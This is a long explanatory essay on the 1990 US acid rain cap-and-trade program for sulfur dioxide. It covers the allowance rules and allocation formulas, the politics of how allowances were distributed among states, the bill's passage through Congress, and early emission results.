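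The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* limits basic Phase II allowances to 8.90 million a year, and a separate provision adds 50,000 for plants in ten high-emission states, bringing the cap to 8.95 million. Congress also authorized up to 530,000 bonus allowances a year until 2009, so the full cap took effect only in 2010.

The EPA's *Highlights of the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* describes the cap as a reduction of 10 million tons from 1980 levels. Power plants emitted about 17.5 million tons in 1980, so the cap of 8.95 million tons cut their emissions by about 8.5 million. The rest of the 10 million would have to come from other sources. In *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, a critique of the program, Moore calls the EPA's description incorrect.

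Owners must install monitors that measure sulfur dioxide continuously. If data are missing and the owner cannot supply a satisfactory substitute, the EPA assumes that the unit ran without pollution controls for the whole period. After each year ends, owners have a short time to buy any allowances they still need. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998) gave this period as 30 days, and the EPA's *Acid Rain Program* page later gave it as 60. The agency then cancels one allowance for every ton emitted.

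An owner whose unit emits more than its allowances cover owes $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation since 1990. The U.S. Code makes this penalty due "without demand", so the EPA does not have to bring a case or negotiate a fine. The agency also deducts the excess tons from the unit's allowances for the following year. In 1990 ICF projected that removing the last ton needed to meet the Phase II cap would cost about $572, less than a third of the $2,000 penalty.

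Owners may save unused allowances for later years, a practice called banking, but may not borrow from future years. Anyone can buy allowances, including brokers who expect prices to rise and environmentalists who want to keep them out of use. However many allowances a plant holds, it must still meet the older federal and state limits that protect the health of people nearby. The trading rules are the same wherever a ton is emitted, but those limits guard against the worst local hot spots.

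### The small auction

The government gives away nearly all the allowances. The EPA withholds 2.8 percent and auctions them every year, with no minimum price. It pays the proceeds to the owners of the units that would otherwise have received those allowances, so the auction raises nothing for the Treasury.

Congress added an auction, which Bush had not proposed, because independent power companies and utilities in fast-growing states feared that established utilities would hoard their allowances and leave none for new plants. As a further safeguard, the law required the EPA to offer some allowances at a fixed price of $1,500.

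Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1996), in *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, describe how congressional staff fought over the auction rules. House staff representing Midwestern states, whose utilities expected to sell allowances, wanted each winner to pay its own bid instead of a single market price because they were sure this would bring in more money. Schmalensee, who worked on the policy for the administration, spent hours trying to convince them that bidders would bid less under that rule. They accused him of not understanding basic economics, and their design became law.

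The auction was meant only to get trading started, and private deals soon accounted for most sales. The auction still takes place every year. The EPA (2026) scheduled the 34th for March 31, 2026, offering 125,000 allowances usable from 2026 and another 125,000 usable from 2033.

### Working out a unit's allowances

The main formulas multiply the fuel a unit used to burn by a standard emission rate. The fuel figure, called the baseline, is generally the unit's average for 1985 to 1987 in mmBtu. Dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons:

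allowances per year = baseline × pounds of sulfur dioxide per mmBtu ÷ 2,000

For example, a large coal unit with a baseline of 30 million mmBtu that emits 4 pounds of sulfur dioxide per mmBtu must cover 60,000 tons a year with allowances. At the Phase I rate of 2.5 pounds, it receives 37,500 allowances, so its owner has to cut emissions by 22,500 tons, buy that many allowances, or do some of each. At the general Phase II rate of 1.2 pounds, it receives 18,000, and the gap grows to 42,000.

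Suppose the owner switches in 1995 to coal that emits 2 pounds per mmBtu. Emissions fall to 30,000 tons a year, which leaves 7,500 spare allowances each year. If the owner banks them all, the unit enters Phase II with 37,500 saved, enough to cover its new shortfall of 12,000 a year for just over three years. The owner can put off buying a scrubber until about 2003. Banking moves some emissions from the first phase to the second, but the total over both phases stays the same.

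For Phase I, Congress listed each unit's allowances in the law itself. For example, Unit 1 at the Colbert plant in Alabama received 13,570 allowances a year, of which the EPA withheld 357 for sale, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Joskow and Schmalensee found 44 units whose listed amounts differed from the formula by more than 1 percent. They attribute these differences largely to Congress's use of older data.

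The Phase II formula is more generous to cleaner units. Under the U.S. Code's *Phase II sulfur dioxide requirements*, a coal unit that emitted between 0.6 and 1.2 pounds per mmBtu generally receives allowances equal to 120 percent of its past emissions. A unit that burned 30 million mmBtu a year and emitted 1 pound per mmBtu produced 15,000 tons a year. It receives 18,000 allowances, the same number as the unit that emitted four times as much, and can sell 3,000 of them without reducing its emissions.

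### Giving allowances away without weakening the cap

Free allocation makes the recipients richer, which can look like a reward for polluting. At an assumed price of $300, the 37,500 allowances in the example are worth $11.25 million a year. But an owner who uses a free allowance gives up the $300 it would sell for, so the owner still gains by removing any ton that costs less than $300 to remove. The same is true if the owner had to buy the allowances.

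The way allowances are distributed does not change the country's total emissions, because the cap fixes the number of allowances. Congress could therefore compensate owners for the cost of the program without reducing its environmental benefit. Unlike the scrubber subsidies in the failed bills, allowances required no electricity tax, and recipients could spend the proceeds however they liked. People expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year once Phase II began, and the government gave up roughly that much revenue by not selling them.

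Giving out free allowances works only if owners cannot get more of them by changing what they do. Title IV mostly meets that condition because it bases allocations on fuel burned in the past. A unit that closes keeps its allowances, while most units that opened after 1995 receive none and must buy them. If closing a plant meant losing its allowances, some owners would keep old plants running just to hold on to them. The rule also gave allowances to the owners of two Wisconsin units on the Phase I list, even though both units had shut down in 1988.

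Allowances must also be easy to trade. If utilities could not trade across state lines, each state would have to cut its emissions to match its own allocation, even if another state could make the cuts for less. Using ICF's cost figures, Joskow and Schmalensee estimated that without interstate trading, an allocation that cut every state's emissions by the same percentage would have cost about 30 percent more than the cheapest possible allocation. The one Congress chose would have cost 5 to 10 percent more than the cheapest, a difference they considered too small to mean much given the quality of the data.

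Economic theory also assumes that owners want to minimize their costs and cannot control the market price. Most utilities were monopolies, and state commissions set their rates. A commission could refuse to let a utility charge customers for spending the commission considered imprudent. Joskow and colleagues point out that a utility would run this risk if it paid more than another utility at the same auction. A cautious manager might therefore choose a scrubber the commission had already approved, even if allowances were cheaper.

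Compensation could also fail to reach the people who bore the costs. Allowances went to the owners of power plants. The law left states in control of electricity rates, so how much of the allowances' value reached customers depended on each state's regulators. Coal miners received none, and those who lost their jobs because a utility switched to western coal got no share of the utility's windfall.

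### The bonus for scrubbers

States that mined high-sulfur coal won a different kind of help. Congress created a reserve of up to 3.5 million extra allowances for owners who chose scrubbers over cleaner coal. The reserve offset the reduction of about 3.5 million tons of sulfur dioxide that starting Phase I in 1995 instead of 1996 would have achieved, so it did not increase total emissions compared with the original timetable.

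Under the U.S. Code, an owner who signed a contract for a scrubber could apply for a two-year extension, and the EPA handled applications in the order they arrived. The unit then received enough extra allowances to cover its old emissions, which in the example means 22,500 in both 1995 and 1996. A scrubber that removes 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide would then reduce emissions from 60,000 tons to 6,000. For each of the next three years, the unit could receive the difference between that and its Phase II formula amount of 18,000. The five-year bonus totals 81,000 allowances, worth $24.3 million at $300 each, on top of the regular 37,500 a year.

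Unlike ordinary free allocation, this bonus affected how owners cut emissions. It gave some owners a reason to install a scrubber and keep burning local coal even when low-sulfur coal would have been cheaper. The cap limited the environmental harm, but the country could end up paying more for the same reduction. Congress thus kept, in the new market program, some of the protection for high-sulfur coal that it had written into the 1977 law.

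### Favors for particular states

Congress gave other allowances directly to regions. Phase I units in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared an extra 200,000 allowances a year, except three plants that sold most of their power to federal uranium-processing facilities. States whose plants were already clean could claim part of a pool of 125,000 a year from 2000 to 2009.

Some provisions describe their beneficiaries so narrowly that only one state or company qualifies. One awards up to 40,000 allowances a year to units in states whose population grew by more than 25 percent between 1980 and 1988 and whose generating capacity exceeded 30 million kilowatts. Florida was the only such state. Another covers small, old units owned by a utility with fewer than 78,000 customers and a specified range of generating capacity, a description that fits the utility in Springfield, Missouri. A third gives 7,000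 allowances to Consolidated Edison of New York, described as a utility that supplies electricity, steam and natural gas to "a city and 1 contiguous county".

To keep these favors from pushing the total above the cap, the law requires the EPA to reduce every unit's basic Phase II allocation by the same percentage. In 1992 the agency calculated that the provisions added up to 9.876 million basic allowances, so it had to cut them by about a tenth to reach 8.90 million. The unit in the example would receive about 16,200 instead of 18,000. Most people involved in the negotiations had expected a cut of less than 5 percent.

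This reduction, known as the ratchet, made bargaining easier. A special provision for one state took only a few allowances from each of the others, so few legislators had much reason to oppose it. Legislators mostly argued for more allowances for plants in their own states and left the EPA to reduce everyone's share later.

The 200,000 allowances a year for the three Midwestern states were an exception. Negotiators added them late, on top of the other Phase I allowances, and they permitted an extra million tons of emissions over five years. Here Congress won a region's support by loosening the limit. The 50,000 a year for ten states in Phase II were also exempt from the ratchet, but the usual figure of 8.95 million already includes them.

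### Who gained and who lost

Joskow and Schmalensee used the EPA's records on 3,842 existing and planned units to examine whether powerful legislators and industries had captured a larger share of the allowances than a simpler rule would have given them. Schmalensee had helped prepare Bush's proposal and negotiate with the Senate, and Joskow had served on the committee that advised the EPA on carrying out the law.

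For Phase I, they compared each state's regular allowances with what it would have received if Congress had applied the 2.5-pound formula to every unit and scaled the results to the same total. For Phase II, they constructed four alternatives:

- Every state's emissions fall by the same percentage.
- Each existing unit receives allowances for its old emission rate or 1.2 pounds, whichever is lower, with a small increase to reach the actual total.
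- Units receive allowances under the law's six basic formulas, without the special favors.
- Allowances go where they would minimize total costs if states could not trade with one another.

The table shows how selected states fared. The Phase II column compares the law with the average of the last three alternatives.

| State | Phase I, compared with the basic formula | Scrubber bonus, yearly average 1995–1999 | Phase II, compared with the alternatives |
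|---|---|---|---|
| California | no units | none | +61,727 |
| New York | −3,034 | 11,673 | +58,992 |
| Illinois | +25,201 | 0 | +57,126 |
| Florida | −2,492 | 33,248 | +27,460 |
| Georgia | −26,123 | 0 | −11,351 |
| Indiana | +47,424 | 104,323 | −14,945 |
| Kentucky | −12,903 | 82,587 | −31,359 |
| Tennessee | −17,100 | 111,374 | −50,057 |
| Pennsylvania | −26,063 | 76,441 | −88,052 |
| West Virginia | −20,961 | 96,131 | −93,666 |

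In Phase II, Congress favored states with cleaner power plants over the states with the most to lose. Units that had emitted at least 1.2 pounds per mmBtu received 4.7 million allowances, down from the 5.4 million they would have received under the simple 1.2-pound rule. Units that had emitted less than 0.6 pounds received 864,000, more than twice their past emissions of 363,000 tons. California's power plants had emitted only about 6,800 tons a year, yet the state's figures imply that they received roughly 92,000 allowances.

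These gains and losses are measured against other ways of giving allowances away. West Virginia's power plants still received about 420,000 free allowances a year, which would have been expensive to buy. Free allocation therefore cushioned the dirtiest states, though less than several obvious alternatives would have.

Joskow and Schmalensee suggest that some of these states had other priorities. Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Kentucky mined more coal than they burned, and their representatives may have cared more about scrubbers and aid for miners than about allowances for utilities. Indiana and Ohio burned more than they mined and did best in Phase I, when they would first face costs. But Georgia did badly in both phases, although it mined no coal and had little reason to give up allowances in return for scrubbers, while Illinois, a large coal producer, did well in both.

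### Votes that never happened

Congress never held a recorded vote on the allocation, so Joskow and Schmalensee simulated votes. They assumed that legislators would support whichever rule gave their state more allowances. In one version, any difference in allowances decided a legislator's vote. In another, legislators whose state gained or lost less than 5 percent were assumed to split evenly and are not included in the counts.

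| Change from one rule to another | Senate, any difference | House, any difference | Senate, 5% or more | House, 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts to the simple 1.2-pound rule | 70–24 | 303–126 | 68–20 | 302–102 |
| Simple 1.2-pound rule to the actual law | 50–44 | 209–220 | 40–24 | 170–113 |
| Six basic formulas to the actual law | 42–52 | 207–222 | 28–28 | 138–106 |
| Lowest-cost allocation to the actual law | 48–46 | 242–187 | 40–40 | 197–168 |

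Equal percentage cuts would have lost heavily because too many states were already clean and would have faced expensive further reductions. The contests involving the actual law were much closer, and some results depended on whether small losses counted. Ignoring small losses is reasonable because the provisions were so complicated that legislators could easily have misjudged whether a rule slightly helped or hurt their state.

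The simulation suggests that a majority could accept the law, but it cannot prove that Congress chose the only stable bargain. Joskow and Schmalensee point out that a majority can always outvote any given allocation by taking some allowances from the minority and sharing them among themselves. The simulation also leaves out deals on other subjects. For example, every state except North Dakota would have gained a little from removing the special rule for plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal. But North Dakota's Quentin Burdick chaired the Senate environment committee, and few senators would have angered him for such a small gain.

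### Where simple theories of political favors failed

Joskow and Schmalensee used regressions to see what predicted Phase II gains and losses across 47 states and the District of Columbia. They tested measures of how dirty a state was, including its emissions and its number of high-sulfur coal miners, and measures of political influence, including close elections and senior positions in Congress.

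Dirtier states did worse in the allocation of allowances, and some kinds of political influence helped. Large states did better if they had been closely contested in the 1988 presidential election or had a competitive race for governor in 1990. States also did better if their representatives held the top positions on the relevant House committee and subcommittees. These factors overlapped so much that the analysis could not separate their effects. In the simplest models, with one factor from each group, they explained between 18 and 40 percent of the differences among states.

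Other supposed sources of power, namely ordinary committee membership, Senate leadership positions and a competitive Senate race, had no statistically significant effect. Michigan and Indiana both lost allowances in Phase II, although John Dingell of Michigan chaired the House committee and Philip Sharp of Indiana chaired its subcommittee on acid rain. Georgia lost allowances in both phases, even though its representative Newt Gingrich was the second-ranking House Republican. Some legislators did win individual favors, as Burdick's lignite rule shows, but a legislator's position poorly predicted who would get them.

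The end of the 1980s deadlock may explain this pattern. A few high-emission states had been safe as long as no bill advanced. Once a law seemed likely, they were a minority bargaining with a larger number of cleaner states. Western senators may also have wanted to retaliate against the Midwest for the 1977 scrubber rule.

Joskow and Schmalensee left party and ideology out of their regressions because they saw no clear split between Democrats and Republicans over the allocation, so their statistics cannot rule out a partisan effect. But Schmalensee had been in the negotiations, which makes their judgment some evidence that legislators bargained over allowances mainly for their states.

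## Whether the market approach won the votes in 1990

Tim Wirth credits emissions trading with ending the deadlock over acid rain. He told McCauley and colleagues that tradable permits gave Democrats a way to make progress on clean air and were "absolutely the key" to it. The bill's route through Congress is better evidence of whether he is right than the haggling over allowances, which can't settle the question because legislators also haggle over bills that are certain to pass. The most serious threats to the bill concerned its total cost and aid for coal miners, and large majorities of both parties voted for it.

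### A veto threat over cost

John Dingell had kept acid rain bills off the House floor for most of the 1980s, but he introduced Bush's proposal in the House on July 27, 1989. John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, introduced it in the Senate a week later. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, trace the text from its introduction. Dingell's committee worked from the president's bill. The Senate environment committee started from a bill by Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, which covered smog, cars and enforcement but had no section on acid rain.

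The Senate committee was attached to ordinary regulation. Heinz's aide Andrew McElwaine recalled that the committee's staff saw no reason to depart from the "holy writ" of Edmund Muskie, the senator behind the 1970 law. Before Bush took office, Chafee's aides had told Heinz's aides that they hoped the new president would not move quickly, because they had their own plans. In November 1989 the committee approved its bill, which now included an acid rain section, by 15 votes to 1.

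It is unclear whether that bill allowed trading. McCauley and colleagues describe it as heavily regulatory, with no emissions trading. Garrett and Winner write that its acid rain section "generally" came from the administration's bill, which relied on trading. Garrett and Winner traced documents two years after the event, while McCauley and colleagues' case study draws on people who had fought the committee and were recalling events more than fifteen years later. Garrett and Winner are therefore probably right about where the text came from, but since they say only "generally", the committee may still have removed or restricted the trading.

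The White House expected the whole bill to cost twice as much as Bush's proposal. On January 19, 1990, four days before the Senate took up the bill, Bush wrote to Bob Dole, the Republican leader, and threatened to veto it because of the cost. Much of the debate that followed was about costs. Senators also argued over a second round of limits on car exhaust, the health risks that would remain after factories had controlled toxic pollutants, and the cuts in utilities' sulfur dioxide emissions.

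On February 1 George Mitchell of Maine, who had succeeded Byrd as majority leader, withdrew the bill and began closed negotiations with the White House. Roger Porter, the president's chief negotiator, says Mitchell proposed the talks because he was not going to bring the administration's bill to the floor. The sessions usually started at about eight in the evening, after the Senate had adjourned, with 10 to 15 senators in the room. Robert Grady remembers bargaining line by line until two in the morning, over pizza and Coke. After 130 hours of talks, the two sides announced an agreement on March 1.

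Environmentalists thought Mitchell had given away too much. The League of Conservation Voters' *Clean Cars and Clean Fuel* (1990) complained that the deal delayed the first round of car standards and made the second conditional. The League's *Controlling Smog* (1990) called the new smog program weaker than existing law in several respects. On cars and smog, the White House was loosening prescriptive rules rather than replacing them with markets.

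The leading senators of both parties had promised to oppose floor amendments, but the Senate adopted 111, many of them minor or technical. One let utilities bank Phase I allowances for use in Phase II. Environmentalists lost the vote on car standards 52 to 46 and the vote on smog 53 to 46.

### The miners and the carmakers

Robert Byrd no longer controlled the Senate's schedule, but he still wanted to protect miners. ICF had estimated that a market in permits would eliminate between 7,000 and 20,000 jobs in northern Appalachia by 2010. Byrd proposed to pay coal workers who lost their jobs half of their salary and benefits for three years, at a cost of about half a billion dollars. Bush told Mitchell and Dole that he would not sign a bill with that provision, and the amendment failed narrowly after last-minute pressure from the White House.

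The House was more willing to help. It added $250 million over five years for workers who lost their jobs because of the law, probably through the Wise amendment, which passed 274 to 146 according to Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 490*. The final law included a program of this kind, with retraining, help with the cost of finding work or moving, and some income support for people in training. This was much less than Byrd had wanted.

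Most of the trouble in the House was about cars. Dingell defended the car industry, and Henry Waxman, whose subcommittee spent six months on the bill, wanted stricter controls. Porter persuaded Dingell to promise a House bill if the Senate produced one. The full committee then reported the bill by 42 votes to 1. On the floor, the rules allowed only amendments specified in advance or acceptable to Dingell, Waxman and two senior Republicans, Norman Lent and Edward Madigan. The last obstacle was a requirement for cars that ran on alternative fuels. According to the Bangor Daily News' *House approves sweeping clean air bill, 401-21*, negotiators spent a day in private talks easing the requirement, and the House passed the bill that night.

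### Four roll calls

Each chamber voted on the bill twice, first on its own version and then on the conference report, the common text negotiated by members of both chambers. The totals are similar and easy to confuse. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55* splits the Senate's first vote by party. For the other votes, the totals in Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 495*, Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 636* and the Los Angeles Times (1990) are enough to work out the minimum number of votes in favor from each party. For example, Democrats held about 260 House seats, so at least 140 of the 401 votes in favor came from Republicans.

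| Vote in 1990 | Result | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, own bill, April 3 | 89–11 | 39 of 45 | 50 of 55 |
| House, own bill, May 23 | 401–21 | at least 140 of about 175 | at least 225 of about 260 |
| House, conference report, October 26 | 401–25 | at least 140 of about 175 | at least 225 of about 260 |
| Senate, conference report, October 27 | 89–10 | at least 34 of 45 | at least 44 of 55 |

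Of the 11 senators who voted no in April, five were Democrats from West Virginia, Illinois and Ohio, which were among the ten states with the highest emissions from power plants. The other six were Republicans from Idaho, Utah, Wyoming, Oklahoma and North Carolina, none of which was in the top ten. Five of the 20 senators from the ten highest-emitting states voted no, compared with 6 of the 80 from other states.

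Region explains the Democrats' votes well but not the Republicans'. Wyoming stood to sell more of its low-sulfur coal under the bill, yet one of its senators voted no. The six Republicans who voted no look more like conservatives who disliked an expensive regulatory law, and the trading program did not win them over. But they were voting on the whole bill, so they may have liked its acid rain section and objected to the rest.

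### The argument and its witnesses

The claim that the market approach won the votes rests on three premises:

1. Earlier opposition to acid rain bills was aimed at the form of regulation.
2. Emissions trading removed that objection.
3. Without trading, the bill would have failed.

The main support for this claim comes from people who promoted trading. Wirth said that a stalled negotiation needs something new, and that tradable permits let people move away from positions they had held for years. Porter remembered that Project 88 gave skeptical Democrats political cover to support the plan. McElwaine said that trading split the Senate Coal Caucus, a group of coal-state senators who had been meeting to derail the bill, and so weakened those who wanted to kill it.

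Fred Krupp told McCauley and colleagues that Congress would probably not have adopted emissions trading for sulfur dioxide without Heinz and Wirth. His claim is about how trading got into the bill, and it leaves open whether a bill without trading would have passed.

These witnesses had reason to be proud of the events they took part in. They spoke between 2005 and 2007, when the program was famous as a success, for a case study produced in partnership with two Heinz philanthropies. Many also read drafts and suggested changes. The 13 people interviewed included only one member of Congress, Wirth, and nobody from the miners' union, the utilities, or Byrd's or Dingell's staff. They are good sources on what the White House and EDF were thinking, but less reliable on why several hundred legislators voted as they did.

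At least one of their memories is wrong. McElwaine said that the divided coal caucus left "just enough votes, including Heinz's, to win final passage", but the Senate passed the bill by a margin of 78 votes in April and the conference report by a margin of 79 in October. He may have been thinking of a closer vote, such as the one on Byrd's amendment.

### What the opponents objected to

The first premise fits some of Reagan's officials, who disliked new regulation in general, although they also doubted that air pollution was a serious problem. It fits Congress less well, because the failed bills of the 1980s had divided regions over money and coal, and trading clauses in the 1984 bills had won no visible conservative support.

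The market approach made Bush's plan less attractive to Byrd in 1990. He wanted the law to force power plants to install scrubbers, because plants with scrubbers could go on burning Appalachian coal, and he saw the lack of a technology mandate as a defect in the plan. Congress later added the scrubber bonus as a concession to people who wanted a more prescriptive law.

The utilities were also divided, according to the fuel they burned and how much they polluted, and the White House moved faster than they expected. One of their trade publications had predicted that Bush would pursue clean coal technology instead of emission controls. Even after William Reilly promised at his confirmation hearing to deal with acid rain first, a spokesperson for the Edison Electric Institute, the industry association, seemed unworried because it would be so hard to draft a bill that could pass Congress. McElwaine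 remembered utility lobbyists arriving with five or six issues, of which the Clean Air Act was only one.

In the Senate votes on cars and smog, senators disagreed about how strict the rules should be and how much they should cost. The votes do not show that senators disliked prescriptive rules, because the winning side was defending a compromise that also consisted largely of prescriptive rules, though milder and cheaper ones.

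### An objection removed and another created

The second premise is partly right. Wirth says that Dole "really liked" tradable permits, and the Heritage Foundation's praise suggests trading made the acid rain plan easier for conservatives to accept. But trading also created an objection that earlier bills had mostly avoided. Porter expected Democrats to see the market mechanisms as a continuation of Bush's work under Reagan to eliminate regulations. Most environmental groups were hostile to trading, and Wirth says Mitchell agreed to it "despite the protestations" of many of them.

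The main ideological objection to emissions trading came from the left, and Democrats held the majority in Congress. There is little sign, however, that Democrats voted against the bill because of trading, since the only five who opposed it in the Senate in April came from states that burned or mined high-sulfur coal. Environmentalists disliked trading but accepted it to get the 10-million-ton cut and the cap.

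Republicans likewise accepted a great deal of regulation of the kind they were supposed to dislike. Bush's own proposal set technology-based standards for sources of 191 hazardous air pollutants. Voteview's summary of the final bill lists pages of requirements for smoggy cities, including vehicle inspections and equipment to capture gasoline vapor at filling stations. In areas with severe smog, employers with at least 100 workers had to get more of them to share rides. The law did use markets in a few other places, such as letting makers of ozone-depleting chemicals trade production allowances, but most of it consisted of direct requirements for companies and states.

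These programs also accounted for most of the cost. *Senate Passes Clean Air Act Amendments* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990) reports that the administration put the cost of the Senate bill at $20 billion a year, on top of the $33 billion the country was already spending on clean air. The White House had estimated the acid rain program at about $4 billion. Thirty-nine of the 45 Republican senators voted for the whole package. Bush praised both kinds of rule in one sentence of his statement after the House vote, welcoming the "innovative emissions trading system" and a standard requiring the best technology to control toxic pollutants (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990).

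Still, the market approach could plausibly have helped the rest of the bill pass by settling the dispute over acid rain, which had been the main obstacle to amending the Clean Air Act since 1981. The journalist Richard Cohen, who wrote a book about the bill, judged that the acid rain section was the most innovative part of Bush's plan and had the greatest effect on the outcome. He wrote that the other sections lacked its creative features and fared worse in Congress. Negotiators agreed on the principles of the acid rain program early and then struggled over the other sections.

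This comparison within one bill is the best evidence for the market explanation, because the president, the Congress and the year were the same for every section. But the sections differed in other ways. Congress had been debating acid rain for a decade and knew the target that environmentalists wanted. The first phase affected about 110 power plants, whereas the smog and car rules affected most large cities and much of industry. Acid rain was also the only major section where negotiators could give allowances to unhappy states. Porter himself called acid rain one of the issues "most ready to go" because it had been stuck for so long and Mitchell badly wanted a bill.

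### The bill without trading

The third premise is counterfactual, and the answer depends on what the bill would have contained instead. The vote totals do show how much support the bill could have lost. About 40 of the 89 senators who voted yes in April would have had to switch for it to lose an ordinary vote. Thirty switches would have sustained a filibuster, the Senate's method of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate, and 23 would have upheld a presidential veto. Final votes usually exaggerate support, because doubters join a bill that is sure to pass, but this bill still had a wide margin.

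A bill that forced every large plant to install a scrubber would probably have had serious trouble passing. It would have cost much more, Bush had already threatened a veto over cost, and Western states would have gained nothing from it. If the Senate committee's bill really contained no trading, its 15-to-1 approval suggests that a more prescriptive bill could still win support from both parties in committee. But the same committee had approved an acid rain bill by 16 to 2 in 1984, and that bill never became law.

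A limit on emission rates that left utilities free to choose their coal is a fairer comparison. It would have kept much of the savings over requiring scrubbers, pleased the same Western coal producers, and given the Northeast cleaner rain. Such a bill might well have passed with Bush and Mitchell behind it, perhaps with a smaller cut in emissions.

Such a bill would have been hard to combine with a firm national cap, however. Fast-growing states needed new power plants, and under a fixed total, every ton a new plant emits has to be offset by a cut elsewhere. Trading lets the new plant's owner buy allowances for those tons. Without it, the government would have had to lower existing plants' limits case by case or let the total rise. Congress also used tradable allowances to compensate states. Some acid rain law would probably have passed within a few years of 1990 without trading, but a law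 with a 10-million-ton cut and a permanent cap seems much less likely.

### What else had changed

People at the time expected Mitchell's succession to Byrd as majority leader to matter. In the fall of 1988, before Bush had any plan for trading, Heinz told the Pennsylvania Coal Association to accept a compromise while it could. He warned that Byrd was about to give up the post and that Mitchell would probably take it. The coal lobby rejected his advice. As majority leader, Mitchell controlled the schedule and used it to keep the bill alive when it seemed likely to fail on the floor. Grady, who negotiated opposite him, said that Mitchell's time and commitment "really made this happen".

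Bush's campaign promise also came before the choice of method. It ended eight years in which the president had opposed any controls on acid rain. Neither the change of president nor the change of Senate leader was enough by itself. Bills had failed before Byrd became majority leader, and a president who favored controls would still have needed a Senate leader willing to schedule a vote.

Cost is harder to separate from trading because trading was supposed to reduce it. Chan and colleagues write that policymakers went ahead based on economic theory and projections that cap-and-trade would be much cheaper than prescriptive rules. The veto threat shows that cost mattered a great deal to Bush, but a cheaper acid rain program was not enough, since the White House then demanded savings elsewhere in the bill.

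Compensation probably helped more with the states in the middle than with those at the extremes. Both of West Virginia's senators voted no in April, although the bill already included help for plants that installed scrubbers. Negotiators later added 200,000 allowances a year for Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, but the number of senators voting no fell only from 11 to 10. Generous allocations to cleaner states, however, may have kept some senators from joining the opposition. Those states had the votes, since Grady's coalition of the Northeast, the West and low-sulfur coal producers could outvote the Midwest and Appalachia once a bill reached the floor.

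Public concern about pollution had also been growing. In late 1987 John Murtha, a Pennsylvania Democrat, tried to protect cities that had missed their smog deadlines from penalties until 1989. The House voted him down and extended the deadline only to August 1988. One congressional aide called the vote a shock, after which "everyone realized that the day of reckoning was coming". Although the vote concerned smog, it suggests that the House had turned toward stricter clean air laws before Bush or trading became a factor. By the summer of 1990, with members about to campaign for reelection, the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Industry Refighting Battles on Clean Air Act* reported very strong support in Congress for a new law.

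The parties were also less polarized on the environment than they later became, which made votes like 39 to 6 and 50 to 5 possible. But they weren't very polarized on acid rain in 1984 either, and that year's bills failed, so weak polarization doesn't explain why a bipartisan majority formed in 1990. The changes that fit the timing, including a new president, a new majority leader and a new policy instrument, all came within about a year of each other, so we can't tell from this one case how much each contributed.

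Stavins later attributed the program's adoption partly to "a healthy dose of chance" that put particular people in key positions. McCauley and colleagues point to C. Boyden Gray at the White House, Brian McLean at the EPA and Joe Goffman, who helped write the ratchet and moved from EDF to the staff of the Senate environment committee while the bill was pending.

### Why legislatures choose one instrument over another

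In 1975 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that established companies prefer direct limits to a pollution tax. A tax charges them for every ton they emit, while a limit costs them only the cleanup and can keep new competitors out. Free allowances give existing plants similar advantages, which helps explain why Congress chose them over the taxes economists had recommended for decades.

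In 1998 Nathaniel Keohane, Richard Revesz and Stavins compared the choice of a policy instrument to a market in which interest groups offer legislators votes, money and other support for the policy they want. Legislators supply it if the support is worth more to them than the effort and the risk. An unfamiliar instrument takes legislators more effort to supply because they and their staff have to learn how it works. A legislator who thinks selling pollution rights is wrong will also demand more support in return for allowing it.

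These theories explain the mixture of rules in the 1990 law fairly well. Car exhaust and urban smog had already been regulated for twenty years, and officials, lawyers and equipment makers understood those rules and had a stake in them. Old power plants had never faced a federal program to control acid rain, so these groups had less to defend there. Krupp thought legislators, like EPA officials, stood to lose power if they could no longer pick technologies. Congress kept some of that power by writing the allocation formulas into the law. Once lobbyists expected trading to become law, they stopped contesting it and lobbied over the allowances instead.

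But a theory about the choice of policy instrument does not explain why Congress passed a law in 1990 after failing to pass one in 1984, because legislators who oppose any control of a pollutant do not need to choose how to control it.

### The president and the legislators

The evidence that trading won the president's sponsorship is much stronger than the evidence that it won legislators' votes. The lower expected cost helped the White House accept the 10-million-ton cut. Bush had already promised to control acid rain, so trading probably affected how far he was prepared to go more than whether he would act.

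Under Reagan, Republicans in Congress had to oppose their own president to vote for acid rain controls. With Bush's sponsorship, voting for them in 1990 meant supporting one of the president's main domestic initiatives. Dole could announce, in *Passage of Clean Air Act* (Dole 1990), that "this is the day we turned the corner". A Republican who admired markets and one who followed Bush would have cast the same vote, so the two motives can't be separated using the roll calls. Later experiments on party cues offer a way to separate them, at least among ordinary voters.

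The fight over Byrd's amendment shows how much depended on the president's signature. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Bush telephoned nine senators shortly before the vote. During the roll call, his chief of staff, John Sununu, called Joseph Biden, a Delaware Democrat, away from the floor and persuaded him to change sides. Biden said he switched only because Sununu had told him there would be no clean air bill that year if the miners' aid passed.

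## What the program achieved from 1995

From 1995 plants had to cover their emissions with allowances, and economists could compare the forecasts behind the 1990 law with what plants emitted and spent. Emissions fell sharply, and cutting them cost less than most forecasters had expected. It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from trading, and so how much more an ordinary emission limit would have cost.

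### Emissions and banking

Schmalensee and Stavins report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012) that power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell 36 percent, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal-fired generation grew 25 percent. Emissions fell to the permanent cap of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and reached 5.1 million in 2010. By then utilities were also responding to stricter rules that the EPA had proposed in late 2003, so the earlier years are a better test of the 1990 law.

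Plants might have emitted less after 1995 even without the law. Ellerman (2003), in *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits*, estimated what each plant would have emitted without the program by multiplying the fuel it burned by its emission rate from shortly before the program began. By this measure, the program cut emissions by 3.9 million tons in 1995, its first year, and by 6.3 million tons in 2001. These figures are too high if cheaper clean coal or other rules would have lowered emission rates anyway.

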